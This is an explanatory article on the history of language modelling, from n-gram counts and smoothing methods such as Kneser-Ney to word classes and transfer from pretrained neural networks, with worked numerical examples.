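# From n-gram counts to pretrained neural language models: how next-word prediction became a route to transferable representations

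## Language models and transfer: the basic ideas

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the start of a sentence, it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and from these it can compute the probability of the whole sentence. For decades engineers built such models as parts of larger systems. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *N-gram Language Models* (2026), a speech recogniser has to choose between "I will be back soonish" and "I will be bassoon dish", which sound alike. The language model gives the first a far higher probability, so the recogniser chooses it. Translation systems also used language models to choose among candidate sentences. Manning, in *History of Natural Language Processing*, traces the term "language model" to Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM in 1975 and notes that researchers did not then see the technology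 as a path to artificial intelligence.

Between about 2008 and 2018, researchers found that training a neural network to predict words could also help with other language tasks, such as finding the names in a news story. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. As the network learns to predict words, its weights come to hold information that can help with those other tasks.

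### From next words to sentences

The chain rule of probability connects the two things a language model does. The probability of a sequence of words equals the product of the probabilities of its words, each taken given all the words before it:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The chain rule is an identity and assumes nothing about language. It is useful because most sentences are new, so nobody can estimate their probabilities by counting how often each one has occurred. Jurafsky and Martin note that even the whole web is too small for that. The chain rule breaks a sentence's probability into the probability of each word given the words before it, and these are difficult but not impossible to estimate.

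Take the sentence "the dog barked loudly" and some made-up probabilities:

| Word | Probability given the words before it | Log loss, −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| dog | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| barked | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| loudly | 0.10 | 2.303 |

Multiplying the middle column gives the sentence a probability of 0.0001. (A real model would also predict an end-of-sentence marker, so that the probabilities of sentences of all lengths add up to one.) As the text gets longer, such products become too small for a computer to store, so programs add logarithms instead. The log loss of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. It is zero for a word predicted with certainty and increases as the probability falls. Here the total log loss is 9.21, an average of 2.303 per word.

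Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here $e^{2.303}=10$. On this sentence the model did as well as one that spread its probability evenly over ten words at every step. If it had given "loudly" a probability of 0.4, the perplexity would have fallen to about 7.1. A probability of zero for "loudly" would have made the probability of the whole sentence zero and the perplexity infinite. To avoid this, builders of count-based models use smoothing, which moves some probability to sequences that never occurred in the training text.

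Perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies. Many models predict tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Suppose a second model splits "barked" into "bark" and "ed" but gives the sentence the same total probability, 0.0001. Its perplexity drops to about 6.3 because the average is over five tokens instead of four, although it predicts the text no better. Jurafsky and Martin also caution that a lower perplexity usually goes with a better speech recogniser or translator but does not guarantee one, so they advise testing the improved model inside the application.

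Log loss also serves as the training signal. Gundersen's *A History of Large Language Models* uses Virginia Woolf's line "Intellectual freedom depends upon material things" as an example. The network receives "intellectual", and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of "freedom". It then receives "intellectual freedom", and the target is "depends", and so on. Each target is the next word in the text, so nobody has to label anything. In *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch*, Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011) had about 204,000 labelled words for training a network to find names, but about 852 million words of unlabelled text.

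### Words as indices and words as vectors

A network computes with numbers, so each word needs a numerical code. The simplest code is the word's position in a list. Programs usually write that position as a one-hot vector, which has one entry for each word in the vocabulary, with a 1 at the word's own position and 0 everywhere else. Krishna (2026) uses "motel" and "hotel" as examples in lecture slides, where the vectors may have 500,000 entries or more. The vectors for any two different words differ in exactly two places, so "hotel" is as far from "motel" as it is from "of".

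This affects what a model can learn from limited data. A very simple program might judge film reviews by adding up one weight for each word present. Training it on reviews that contain "wise" changes the weight for "wise" but not the weight for "smart". If "smart" never occurs in the training reviews, the program has no learned weight for it.

A vector whose entries stand for shared properties behaves differently. Hewitt (2025), in *Text Representation and Language Modeling*, uses the words "smart", "wise" and "worse", and invented numbers will do for the properties. Let the three entries stand for approval, mental ability and comparison:

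- smart: (0.9, 0.8, 0.0)
- wise: (0.8, 0.9, 0.0)
- worse: (−0.9, 0.0, 1.0)

Adding up the differences entry by entry puts "smart" 0.2 away from "wise" and 3.6 away from "worse". The review program now has one weight per property instead of one per word. If reviews with "wise" in them raise the weight on approval, the score for "smart" rises too, even if "smart" wasn't in the training data. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) give the general reason in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*: the output of a neural network varies smoothly with its input, so words with nearby vectors lead to similar predictions. A network can learn these vectors while it learns to predict words, so nobody has to write them by hand.

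A representation is the set of numbers that a model computes for a word or a text and passes on to its later layers. A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers for a word that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A contextual representation also depends on the surrounding text, so "bank" can have one vector beside "river" and another beside "loan".

### Reusing a trained network

Pretraining means training a network on one task, usually with unlabelled text, before training it on the task of interest, called the downstream task. Transfer is any improvement on the downstream task that comes from pretraining.

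Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019), in *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, distinguish two main ways to transfer a pretrained network to a new task. The first uses frozen features: the network's weights stay fixed, and its representations of the downstream text become the input to a second model built for the task. This takes little compute because the pretrained network has to process each text only once. The second is fine-tuning, which continues to update the pretrained weights during training on the downstream task. It usually requires only a small new output layer, trained from scratch. The two approaches can also be mixed, as when Collobert and colleagues transferred only the word vectors to a new network and updated them during downstream training.

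### The tasks and how researchers score them

Six downstream tasks recur in the research on pretraining. Four label words or phrases within a sentence, sentiment classification labels a whole text, and natural language inference labels a pair of texts. The sentence about John comes from Collobert and colleagues.

| Task | What the system must produce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | The grammatical category of every word | In "John ate the apple", "ate" is a past-tense verb |
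| Chunking | The short phrases in a sentence, with their types | "John" and "the apple" are noun phrases, "ate" a verb phrase |
| Named entity recognition | The names in a text and what kind of thing each one names | "John" is a person |
| Semantic role labelling | The part each phrase plays in what a verb describes | For "ate", "John" is the eater and "the apple" the thing eaten |
| Sentiment classification | Whether a text is positive or negative | "A dull, overlong film" is negative |
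| Natural language inference | Whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or leaves it open | "John ate the apple" implies "John ate some fruit" |

Plain accuracy, the share of answers that are right, works for part-of-speech tagging, where every word has a tag, and for the two classification tasks. It works badly for names. Most words are not part of a name, so a program that never finds any would still label most words correctly. Researchers use the F1 score instead. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are right, recall is the share of the right answers that the system found, and F1 combines them:

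$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Suppose a text contains ten names, and a system marks eight phrases, six of them correctly. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6, and F1 is about 0.67, which papers often print as 67. Standard scoring counts whole phrases, so marking only "John" where the text has "John Smith" counts as both a wrong answer and a missed name.

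### Measuring transfer

The basic way to measure transfer is to compare the same downstream system with and without pretraining. In named entity recognition, the network of Collobert and colleagues reached an F1 of 81.47 with randomly initialized word vectors and 87.58 with vectors pretrained on Wikipedia. Both runs used the same network design and labelled data, so the 6.1-point gain is a fair estimate of transfer in that setting. Further pretraining with added news text and a larger vocabulary raised the score to 88.67. This extra gain is harder to interpret because the added text and the labelled data both came from Reuters, and some of the gain may reflect that match.

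None of these scores beat the benchmark, an established system that scored 89.31. A paper can show that pretraining helps a given system without showing that the result is the best available, or the reverse.

Small differences in score can be due to chance, because training the same network from another random start gives a slightly different score. Peters and colleagues put the standard deviation at about 0.2 points for named entity recognition, so a gap of 0.2 on that task means little. Their results also show that the measured benefit can depend a lot on how a network is reused, so a researcher who tries only one method could underrate it. They tested ELMo and BERT, two pretrained networks from 2018. ELMo was pretrained as a language model, and BERT mainly by filling in hidden words. On a task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same, BERT scored 84.8 with fine-tuning and 78.1 with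 frozen features. On natural language inference, ELMo scored higher with frozen features (79.6) than with fine-tuning (76.4).

Transfer can also be expressed as an amount of data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained networks on English text, fine-tuned them on code in the programming language Python, and worked out how much additional Python a network of the same size would have needed to reach the same log loss from scratch. For a network with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, the answer was roughly a thousand times the Python it actually had. Where Python was scarce, the amount followed a simple formula,

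$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{0.18}\,N^{0.38}$$

where $D_T$ is the data that pretraining was worth, $D_F$ the fine-tuning data, $N$ the number of weights and $k$ a constant. Because the exponent on $D_F$ is well below one, pretraining multiplies the data by less and less as the real data grow. Transfer can even be negative: with plentiful Python, their smallest networks did better without any pretraining. The downstream task here was itself a matter of predicting text, and Hernandez and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds for tasks with human labels. A related quantity appears in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024), where the "transfer gap" stands for the most that pretraining could contribute if the supply of pretraining data were unlimited.

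Probes measure what information a representation holds. A researcher runs text through a trained network, collects the numbers at one layer, and trains a small classifier to predict some property from them, such as each word's part of speech. Belinkov (2021) asks in *Probing Classifiers* whether an accuracy of 87.8 per cent is good. The answer depends on the comparison, because probes on networks with random weights also recover a good deal of information. A flexible probe may also memorise the label of each word. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract that score from the real one. A probe that passes such checks shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it or that it would improve a downstream system.

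### Three claims about pretraining

Discussions of language-model pretraining often run together three claims:

1. Features learned from language modelling help on some other task.
2. They help across many tasks.
3. Next-word prediction in particular is the reason they help.

A single careful comparison with and without pretraining can show that features help on a particular task. The named entity result above is this kind of evidence, and it would hold even if the same vectors had failed on every other task.

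Peters and colleagues describe the aim of much pretraining as learning "universal" representations, suitable for any downstream task. Testing whether a pretrained network achieves this requires trying the same network on a varied set of tasks, preferably ones that were not selected because it did well on them. Failures on individual tasks are evidence against universality, and an average score can hide them.

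To show that next-word prediction is the reason pretrained networks transfer well, researchers have to compare it with other training objectives while holding the text, the size of the network and the amount of training fixed. A pretrained network has processed far more text than an untrained one, and its weights start from better values, which a different objective might also have produced from the same text. Jurafsky and Martin credit word prediction alone with teaching large language models a great deal about language. Their claim rules out other sources of training for those models, but it doesn't establish whether another objective would have taught them as much.

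The name "language model" adds to the confusion, because researchers have also applied it to networks that do not predict the next word. Collobert and colleagues trained theirs to score a window of eleven words higher than the same window with its middle word replaced. BERT predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, and *An Overview of Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) notes that such a model does not follow the chain rule. Gains from either network can support the claims about usefulness and breadth, but they cannot by themselves show that predicting the next word produces useful features.

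## N-gram models: prediction from counts

An n-gram model predicts each word from the few words before it, using counts of how often those words occurred together in a body of text, or corpus. A bigram model looks at one previous word and a trigram model at two. A unigram model looks at none and simply gives every word its overall frequency. In the chain rule, the last n−1 words stand in for the whole history:

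$$P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\approx P(w_t\mid w_{t-n+1},\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The approximation is crude because a word can depend on something said a page earlier. N-gram models were still the standard method for decades because the counts are easy to collect from enough text.

### From letter counts to speech recognition

In 1913 the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov classified 20,000 letters of Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin* as vowels or consonants. About 43 per cent were vowels. Knowing whether one letter was a vowel helped predict whether the next would be, because the next letter was a vowel only 13 per cent of the time after a vowel but 66 per cent of the time after a consonant.

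Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, applied the same idea to English in 1948. To imitate a bigram model without building a table, he opened a book at random and picked a word. He then turned to another page, read until he found that word again, and wrote down the word after it. Repeating this with each new word produced a text that included the phrase "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". Neighbouring words fit together, but the phrase as a whole doesn't make sense.

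In 1951 Shannon measured how well people predict text by asking a reader to guess it letter by letter. In one passage of 102 characters, the first guess was right 79 times. From the number of guesses readers needed, he estimated that English has between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character when the reader knows the preceding 100 letters. Bits per character is the average log loss with logarithms to base 2. Assigning equal probability to the 26 letters and a space would give 4.75 bits per character. The upper estimate of 1.3 bits corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5 per character.

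The IBM speech group under Jelinek gave these statistics a practical job in the 1970s. Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe the set-up, which engineers call the noisy-channel model. An acoustic model estimates how probable the recorded sound $A$ would be if the speaker had said the sentence $W$. The language model estimates how probable $W$ is in the first place. The recogniser picks the sentence with the highest product:

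$$\hat W=\arg\max_W\;P(A\mid W)\,P(W)$$

Suppose the audio fits "I will be bassoon dish" twice as well as "I will be back soonish", but the language model gives the second sentence a thousand times the probability of the first. The second sentence's combined score is then 500 times higher. The speech recogniser needs one number for each candidate sentence and uses it only for ranking.

### Most word sequences never occur

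The simplest way to turn counts into probabilities is to divide. If $c$ stands for the number of times a sequence occurs in the corpus, the trigram estimate for a word $w$ after the words $u$ and $v$ is

$$P(w\mid u,v)=\frac{c(u,v,w)}{c(u,v)}$$

Statisticians call this the maximum likelihood estimate, because no other choice of trigram probabilities makes the training text more probable. It fails on new text containing trigrams that are absent from the training text. In *An empirical study of smoothing techniques for language modeling*, Chen and Goodman (1999) point out that a single such trigram gives the correct transcription a probability of zero, and a typical speech recogniser will then reject it however clear the recording is.

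Unseen trigrams are very common. Bengio and colleagues used a corpus of Associated Press news with a vocabulary of 17,964 words, which they had reduced from 148,721 by merging rare words and names. That vocabulary allows about 5.8 trillion trigrams. The training text had 13,994,528 words, so it could have contained at most about one in every 414,000 of them. Most of the missing trigrams are nonsense such as "of of the", and a model loses little by ruling them out. But many sensible ones are missing too, and both kinds have a count of zero. Longer contexts make this worse, since the same vocabulary allows about $1.9\times10^{21}$ sequences of five words.

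Adding one to every count removes the zeros, but it gives far too much probability to unseen n-grams. Suppose a history occurred ten times and the same word followed it every time. With a vocabulary of 17,964 words, that word's probability falls from 1 to 11/17,974, or about 0.0006, and words that never followed the history get the rest. In Chen and Goodman's experiments, adding one or a smaller amount generally did much worse than even their simple baseline.

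### Borrowing from shorter contexts

Better smoothing methods use the fact that shorter sequences are more common. A corpus that lacks "cheap black coffee" may well contain "black coffee" and probably contains "coffee".

Jelinek and Robert Mercer, also at IBM, proposed in 1980 to mix the estimates:

$$P_{\text{JM}}(w\mid u,v)=\lambda\,\frac{c(u,v,w)}{c(u,v)}+(1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{JM}}(w\mid v)$$

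The last term is a mixture of the bigram estimate and a unigram estimate, so every word gets some probability. The weight λ should be high for a history that occurred a thousand times and low for one that occurred twice. There is too little data to fit a separate weight for every history, and one weight for all of them works poorly, so Jelinek's group sorted histories into bins by their counts and fitted one weight per bin. They had to fit the weights on text left out of the counts, because raw counts fit the text they came from better than any mixture does, and the best λ on the training text would always be 1.

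Slava Katz's method, from 1987, uses the shorter context only when the longer sequence has never occurred. For bigrams, with $r=c(v,w)$:

$$P_{\text{Katz}}(w\mid v)=\begin{cases}d_r\,\dfrac{c(v,w)}{c(v)} & \text{if } r>0\\[2ex]\alpha(v)\,P(w) & \text{if } r=0\end{cases}$$

The discount $d_r$ shrinks the estimates for pairs that did occur, and $\alpha(v)$ shares out what this frees among the pairs that did not, so that the probabilities add up to one. Researchers call this back-off. Katz took the discounts from a formula by the statistician I. J. Good, which replaces a count $r$ with

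$$r^*=(r+1)\,\frac{n_{r+1}}{n_r}$$

where $n_r$ is the number of different sequences that occurred exactly $r$ times. If 1,000 pairs occurred once and 300 occurred twice, a pair that occurred once counts as 2 × 300/1,000, or 0.6. Katz treated counts above five as reliable and left them alone.

### Why Kneser-Ney smoothing counts contexts

Both methods fall back on how frequent a word is overall, and this can mislead. Chen and Goodman give the example of "Francisco", which may be common in a corpus and yet occur only after "San". Its high frequency then gives no reason to expect it after any other word. Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney proposed in 1995 to base the fallback estimate on the number of different words that a word follows. In the version that Chen and Goodman recommend, the bigram formula is

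$$P_{\text{KN}}(w\mid v)=\frac{\max\{c(v,w)-D,\,0\}}{c(v)}+\frac{D\,N(v\,\cdot)}{c(v)}\times\frac{N(\cdot\,w)}{N(\cdot\,\cdot)}$$

Here $D$ is a fixed discount between 0 and 1, $N(v\,\cdot)$ is the number of different words that follow $v$, $N(\cdot\,w)$ is the number of different words that come before $w$, and $N(\cdot\,\cdot)$ is the number of different pairs in the corpus.

A made-up corpus of 100 word pairs, 60 of them different, shows the effect. "Francisco" occurs eight times, always after "San". "Coffee" occurs four times, once each after "black", "hot", "strong" and "more". "Cheap" occurs five times and is followed by three different words, none of them "Francisco" or "coffee". With $D=0.75$, the model sets aside 0.75 × 3/5 = 0.45 of the probability after "cheap" for the fallback estimate.

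| | Francisco | coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences | 8 | 4 |
| Different words before it | 1 | 4 |
| Fallback estimate from occurrences | 8/100 = 0.080 | 4/100 = 0.040 |
| Fallback estimate from contexts | 1/60 = 0.017 | 4/60 = 0.067 |
| Probability after "cheap", using occurrences | 0.036 | 0.018 |
| Probability after "cheap", using contexts | 0.0075 | 0.030 |

"Cheap Francisco" is twice as probable as "cheap coffee" if the model counts how often each word occurs, but only a quarter as probable if it counts the distinct contexts each word appears in. The model that counts contexts still predicts "Francisco" after "San". If "San" occurs ten times, eight of them before "Francisco" and two before "Diego", the probability of "Francisco" is about 0.73.

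A good model should predict each word about as often as it occurs, which gives a mathematical reason to count contexts as well. Subtracting 0.75 from the count of each of the 60 different pairs frees 45 counts in total. "Francisco" loses 0.75, because it appears in only one kind of pair, and "coffee" loses 3. Redistributing the 45 counts by frequency gives "Francisco" 8 per cent of them, or 3.6, so its expected count over the whole corpus is 10.85, although it occurred 8 times. "Coffee" gets 1.8, so its expected count is 2.8 instead of 4. Redistributing them by contexts gives "Francisco" 1/60 of the 45, or 0.75, and "coffee" 3, which restores both words to their original counts. Chen and Goodman derive the formula from the requirement that expected counts match actual ones.

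### Comparing the methods

Before 1999 it was hard to tell which smoothing method to use, because most papers compared two methods on one or two corpora and at a single training size. Katz, for example, had tested on 100 sentences and concluded that back-off did at least as well as the Jelinek-Mercer mixture. Chen and Goodman reimplemented the main methods and ran them on four corpora: the mixed texts of the Brown corpus, newspaper text, transcripts of broadcast news, and telephone conversations. Training sets ranged from about a hundred sentences to ten million on the newspaper text. They also tuned each method's settings on separate text for each training set. This tuning mattered because a bad setting could raise cross-entropy by more than one bit per word.

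Kneser-Ney smoothing and its variants performed best at every training size, on every corpus, for both bigrams and trigrams. The Jelinek-Mercer mixture did better than Katz's back-off on small training sets and worse on large ones, with the crossover for trigrams on the two news corpora at roughly 50,000 to 100,000 sentences. In a breakdown by count, Katz's method was the most accurate for sequences that had occurred many times, which explains why it did better on large corpora, where such sequences make up more of the text. Kneser-Ney was the most accurate for rare sequences.

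The same breakdown showed that the ideal discount for sequences seen once or twice differs from that for more frequent ones. Chen and Goodman therefore replaced $D$ with three discounts, for counts of one, two, and three or more. This "modified Kneser-Ney" performed better still, and they found that better smoothing also improved speech recognition. Modified Kneser-Ney became the usual n-gram baseline, and Bengio and colleagues used it when they tested their neural model.

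Even with good smoothing, a longer context helps an n-gram model only if the corpus is large enough for the longer sequences to recur. "A Neural Probabilistic Language Model" (2003) reports that going from three-word to five-word sequences lowered perplexity only from 323 to 321 for models trained on 800,000 words of the Brown corpus, but from 127 to 117 for models trained on 14 million words of news.

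### Counting at web scale

Machine translation gave researchers a reason to find much more text. Translation systems used the same product rule as speech recognisers, with a translation model in place of the acoustic model. As *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) notes, the translation model needs examples of translated sentences, which are scarce, but the language model can learn from any text in the target language.

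In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) used up to 2 trillion tokens at Google to build models with as many as 300 billion n-grams. Kneser-Ney smoothing required a lot of computation at that size, so they introduced a less demanding substitute called Stupid Backoff. If the whole sequence occurs in the corpus, its score is the ratio of counts. If not, the program drops the earliest word, looks up the shorter sequence and multiplies its score by a fixed penalty, 0.4 in their experiments. The scores aren't probabilities because they don't add up to one, but a system that only ranks candidates doesn't need probabilities. In a patent application with the same title, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008) explain that the practical advantage is computing the fallback score directly from relative frequencies, without normalising across the many machines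 that hold the table. They found that the method came close to Kneser-Ney in quality as the data grew.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) scaled n-gram models up to 5 trillion tokens and contexts of any length, after neural networks had replaced them in most uses. A table of counts would have been too large to store, since five-word sequences alone would take 28 terabytes for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, and longer ones far more. *Infini-gram* instead stores the corpus with a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of what follows it. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to one another in the list, and the program counts them by finding the first and the last. Building the list for 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days on one machine. To predict a token, the model finds the longest stretch of text just before it that also occurs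 in the corpus, and counts which tokens came next there.

The accuracy tests used 360 billion tokens, after the removal of documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. The model gave the actual next token more than half the probability 47 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for a five-gram model with the same data. When the matching stretch was at least 15 tokens long, the figure was above 75 per cent. The model was good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names, but poor at recalling facts, such as which name should come next.

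Mixing these predictions with those of a neural network lowered the network's perplexity. For Llama-2 70B, a network with 70 billion weights that Meta released in 2023, perplexity fell from 4.65 to 4.20, and to 3.95 when the counts came from 1.8 trillion tokens of text. Some of the gain comes from the extra text. Mixing closed 34 per cent of the gap to perfect prediction for a version of GPT-2 with 1.6 billion weights, which had not trained on the counted corpus, but only 16 per cent for a slightly smaller network that had. The 16 per cent gain is more informative, because it means the counts held information that the network had failed to learn from the same text. However, the mixture was no better at writing. In early trials the counts sometimes proposed completely irrelevant tokens, which sent the text off course.

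### How much of a network's prediction counts reproduce

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) examines how often predictions from simple counts match those of a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. The main experiments used a transformer with 160 million weights and a corpus of simple children's stories. Nguyen defined several hundred counting rules over the last seven tokens. A rule may keep a token, ignore it or accept any token in its place. For example, after "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed exactly those words, and another counts what followed "the", any word, and "dog".

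For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities came closest to the network's, then checked whether both had the same favourite token.

| Rules available, using up to seven tokens of context | Same top token as the network |
|---|---|
| Stupid Backoff, with no choice of rule | 56.7% |
| Best-matching run of the most recent tokens | 65.6% |
| Best match when rules may also ignore tokens | 71.1% |
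| Best match when rules may also use wildcards | 78.0% |

A different measure of closeness raised the last figure to 79 per cent, and on Wikipedia, with a network of 1.4 billion weights, the best match was 68 per cent. These higher figures call for caution because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the network's answer, and with hundreds of rules, some will agree by luck. Predicting the network's next output would also require knowing which rule to pick, and Nguyen calls the rules descriptions, not explanations. The 56.7 per cent figure doesn't have this problem, so on very simple text an ordinary n-gram model agrees with a small transformer on the top token a little more than half the time. Top-token agreement doesn't measure how the two models distribute the rest of their probability.

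*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examines over 1,400 snapshots of networks of three designs, with 14 million to 12 billion weights, and records the probability each gave to words in ordinary sentences. Three quantities explained up to 98 per cent of the variation in probability from word to word: the word's frequency, its n-gram probability, and how similar its meaning was to that of the words before it. The similarity measure comes from word vectors rather than n-gram counts. The sentences had no capital letters after the first word, which excluded most names.

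Both studies found that, during training, a network's predictions first resemble word frequencies, then bigram counts, then counts over longer and longer contexts, moving away from the shorter-context counts as they approach the longer ones. Michaelov and colleagues found that larger networks move further away. A network therefore becomes less like a simple n-gram model as its predictions improve. Yet Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, found that the networks closest to n-gram counts are the best at predicting how long people's eyes rest on each word.

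These correlations don't show that a network does any counting inside. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) provides some direct evidence. It searches trained transformers for the weights that produce bigram predictions, and finds a set that is necessary and sufficient for those predictions and also matters for the performance of the whole network. So transformers seem to contain something like a bigram table.

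### Why a count table gives other tasks little to reuse

An n-gram table treats every word as a separate symbol. Bengio and colleagues argue that seeing the sentence "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should make "A dog was running in a room" more plausible, since "cat" and "dog" play similar roles, as do "bedroom" and "room". But in a trigram table, the first sentence adds one to the counts for "the cat is", "cat is walking" and so on, and changes no entry that contains "dog".

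Back-off smoothing shares evidence between long and short contexts, but not between similar words. If neither "dog is" nor "piano is" occurred in the corpus, a back-off model gives "walking" the same probability after both, based on how often it follows "is".

This weakness was tolerable in speech recognition and translation, because those systems needed only a score for each candidate sentence. A system for finding names has to identify what kind of word each one is. The table records how often a word occurs and which words come next to it, but not which other words are like it. The name-finding system therefore has the same problem as the film-review program that learned about "wise" but nothing about "smart".

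*The COUNT* (2026) converts n-gram counts into a form that a transformer can use. It looks up the most frequent continuations of the preceding tokens in a fixed n-gram table, takes the vectors that the transformer has learned for those continuations, and adds a weighted combination of them to the transformer's input. These vectors add information about similarities between words to the table's counts.

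N-gram counts already contain evidence of similarities between words. Words such as "sat", "ate" and "slept" follow both "cat" and "dog", so the rows for "cat" and "dog" in a bigram table look alike. An ordinary n-gram model uses one row at a time and does not compare them, although class-based n-gram models partly make up for this by pooling the counts of words in the same group.

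## Word classes and co-occurrence vectors

Linguists had already given a reason to expect similar words to have similar rows in a bigram table. Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings, as "oculist" and "eye-doctor" do. J. R. Firth wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Some researchers used this idea, called the distributional hypothesis, to sort words into classes, and others used it to give each word a vector of counts. Both the classes and the vectors helped as features in other tasks before anyone transferred features from a neural language model.

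### Word classes from a bigram model

Brown, deSouza and colleagues (1992), in *Class-Based n-gram Models of Natural Language*, describe a model built at IBM in which every word belongs to exactly one class. The bigram version predicts the class of the next word from the class of the previous word, and then predicts the word from its class:

$$P(w_t\mid w_{t-1})=P(c_t\mid c_{t-1})\,P(w_t\mid c_t)$$

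With 260,741 words and 1,000 classes, a class-based bigram model has about 1.26 million probabilities to estimate, compared with 68 billion for a bigram model over words. But if "John" and "George" are in the same class, the class-based model can distinguish them only by how frequent each name is overall.

Nobody tells the program what the classes are. It looks for the ones that give the training text the highest probability. Brown and colleagues show that, for a long text, these are the classes with the highest average mutual information between neighbours:

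$$I=\sum_{c,\,c'}P(c,c')\log\frac{P(c,c')}{P(c)\,P(c')}$$

Here $P(c,c')$ is the share of adjacent word pairs whose first word is in class $c$ and whose second is in class $c'$. Mutual information is zero when the class of one word gives no information about the class of the next. No practical method is known for finding the best classes, so the program uses a greedy one. It starts with every word in its own class and repeatedly merges the two classes whose merger reduces mutual information the least. When it reaches the desired number of classes, it moves single words between classes as long as this increases mutual information.

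Take a made-up text of twelve sentences: "the cat slept" twice, "the cat ate" twice, "the dog ate" four times and "the coffee cooled" four times. Full stops count as words, and each sentence begins after one. Some of the possible first merges cost the following:

| Merge | Mutual information lost (bits) |
|---|---|
| cat and dog | 0.052 |
| slept and ate | 0.052 |
| slept and cooled | 0.115 |
| cat and coffee | 0.167 |
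| cat and slept | 0.230 |

"Cat" and "dog" both follow "the" and can both precede "ate", so treating them as one class loses little. Merging "slept" with "ate" loses the same amount, and once the program has made either merge, the other loses nothing more. The model then gives "slept" a probability of 0.25 after "dog", although "dog slept" never occurs in the text, because the class of "cat" and "dog" is always followed by the class of "slept" and "ate", and "slept" accounts for two of the latter's eight occurrences. The probability of "slept" after "coffee" is still zero, a distinction that back-off smoothing could not make.

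Brown and colleagues divided their 260,741 words into 1,000 classes using 366 million words of text. Comparing every pair of words would have taken too long, so the program first gave each of the 1,000 most frequent words its own class. It then added the remaining words one at a time, and after each addition it merged the two classes whose merger lost the least average mutual information between adjacent classes. One of the resulting classes contained days of the week and another contained months. A third consisted of "that" and the typing errors "tha" and "theat". Brown and colleagues chose these examples because they were interesting, and their random sample is messier, with one class containing "little", "prima" and "trifle".

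Classes alone did not improve prediction. On the Brown corpus, a trigram model over classes had a perplexity of 271, compared with 244 for a trigram model over words. Mixing the two lowered it to 236, about 3 per cent better than the word model. Classes fill many gaps in the counts. Brown and colleagues estimated that 14.7 per cent of the word trigrams in new text would be missing from the training text, but only 3.8 per cent of the class trigrams. However, classes also blur distinctions between words that word counts capture. The class model needed only about a third of the storage of the word model.

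### Using the classes in other tasks

If the program keeps merging until only one class remains, the order of the merges forms a binary tree with the words as its leaves. The path from the root to a word can be written as a string of digits, 0 for each left turn and 1 for each right turn. Koo, Carreras and Collins (2008), in *Simple Semi-supervised Dependency Parsing*, illustrate this with eight words. "Apple" the company has the path 010, "IBM" 011, and "apple" the fruit 000. Keeping only the first digits of each path gives larger or smaller classes:

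| Digits kept | Classes |
|---|---|
| 1 | apple, pear, Apple, IBM / bought, run, of, in |
| 2 | apple, pear / Apple, IBM / bought, run / of, in |
| 3 | Every word in its own class |

A system for another task can take several of these prefixes as input for each word and learn from its labelled data which are useful. David Magerman's Spatter, a 1995 program that worked out the grammatical structure of sentences, already used word clusters of this kind to estimate which words attach to which.

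Miller, Guinness and Zamanian (2004) returned to the idea in *Name Tagging with Word Clusters and Discriminative Training*, after a potential customer turned down their name finder. The name finder needed about 150,000 labelled words to work reasonably well, and labelling them took one person nearly four days. They clustered the words in about 100 million words of *Wall Street Journal* text, and gave a new tagger the first 8, 12, 16 and 20 digits of the paths for the current, previous and next words. If "AT&T" never occurs in the labelled data but its path shares a prefix with those of known company names, the tagger can still recognise it as a company. Similarly, a tagger that has learned that people's names often come before "reported" can apply this to "announced" if the two verbs are in the same cluster.

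The new tagger passed an F1 of 90 with 50,000 labelled words, while the old one needed 150,000. With a million labelled words, the new tagger scored 96.08 to the old one's 94.72, making a quarter fewer errors. The two taggers used different learning methods, but without the cluster features the new one was no better than the old one with any amount of labelled data, so the clusters probably caused the gain. Miller and colleagues also report reaching 90 with only 13 per cent as much labelled data, but that figure includes the effect of a second technique, in which the program selects the sentences it tags with the least confidence for people to label. In the same year, Freitag (2004) reported results near the best of the time in *Trained Named Entity Recognition Using Distributional Clusters*, without using part-of-speech tags or lists of names.

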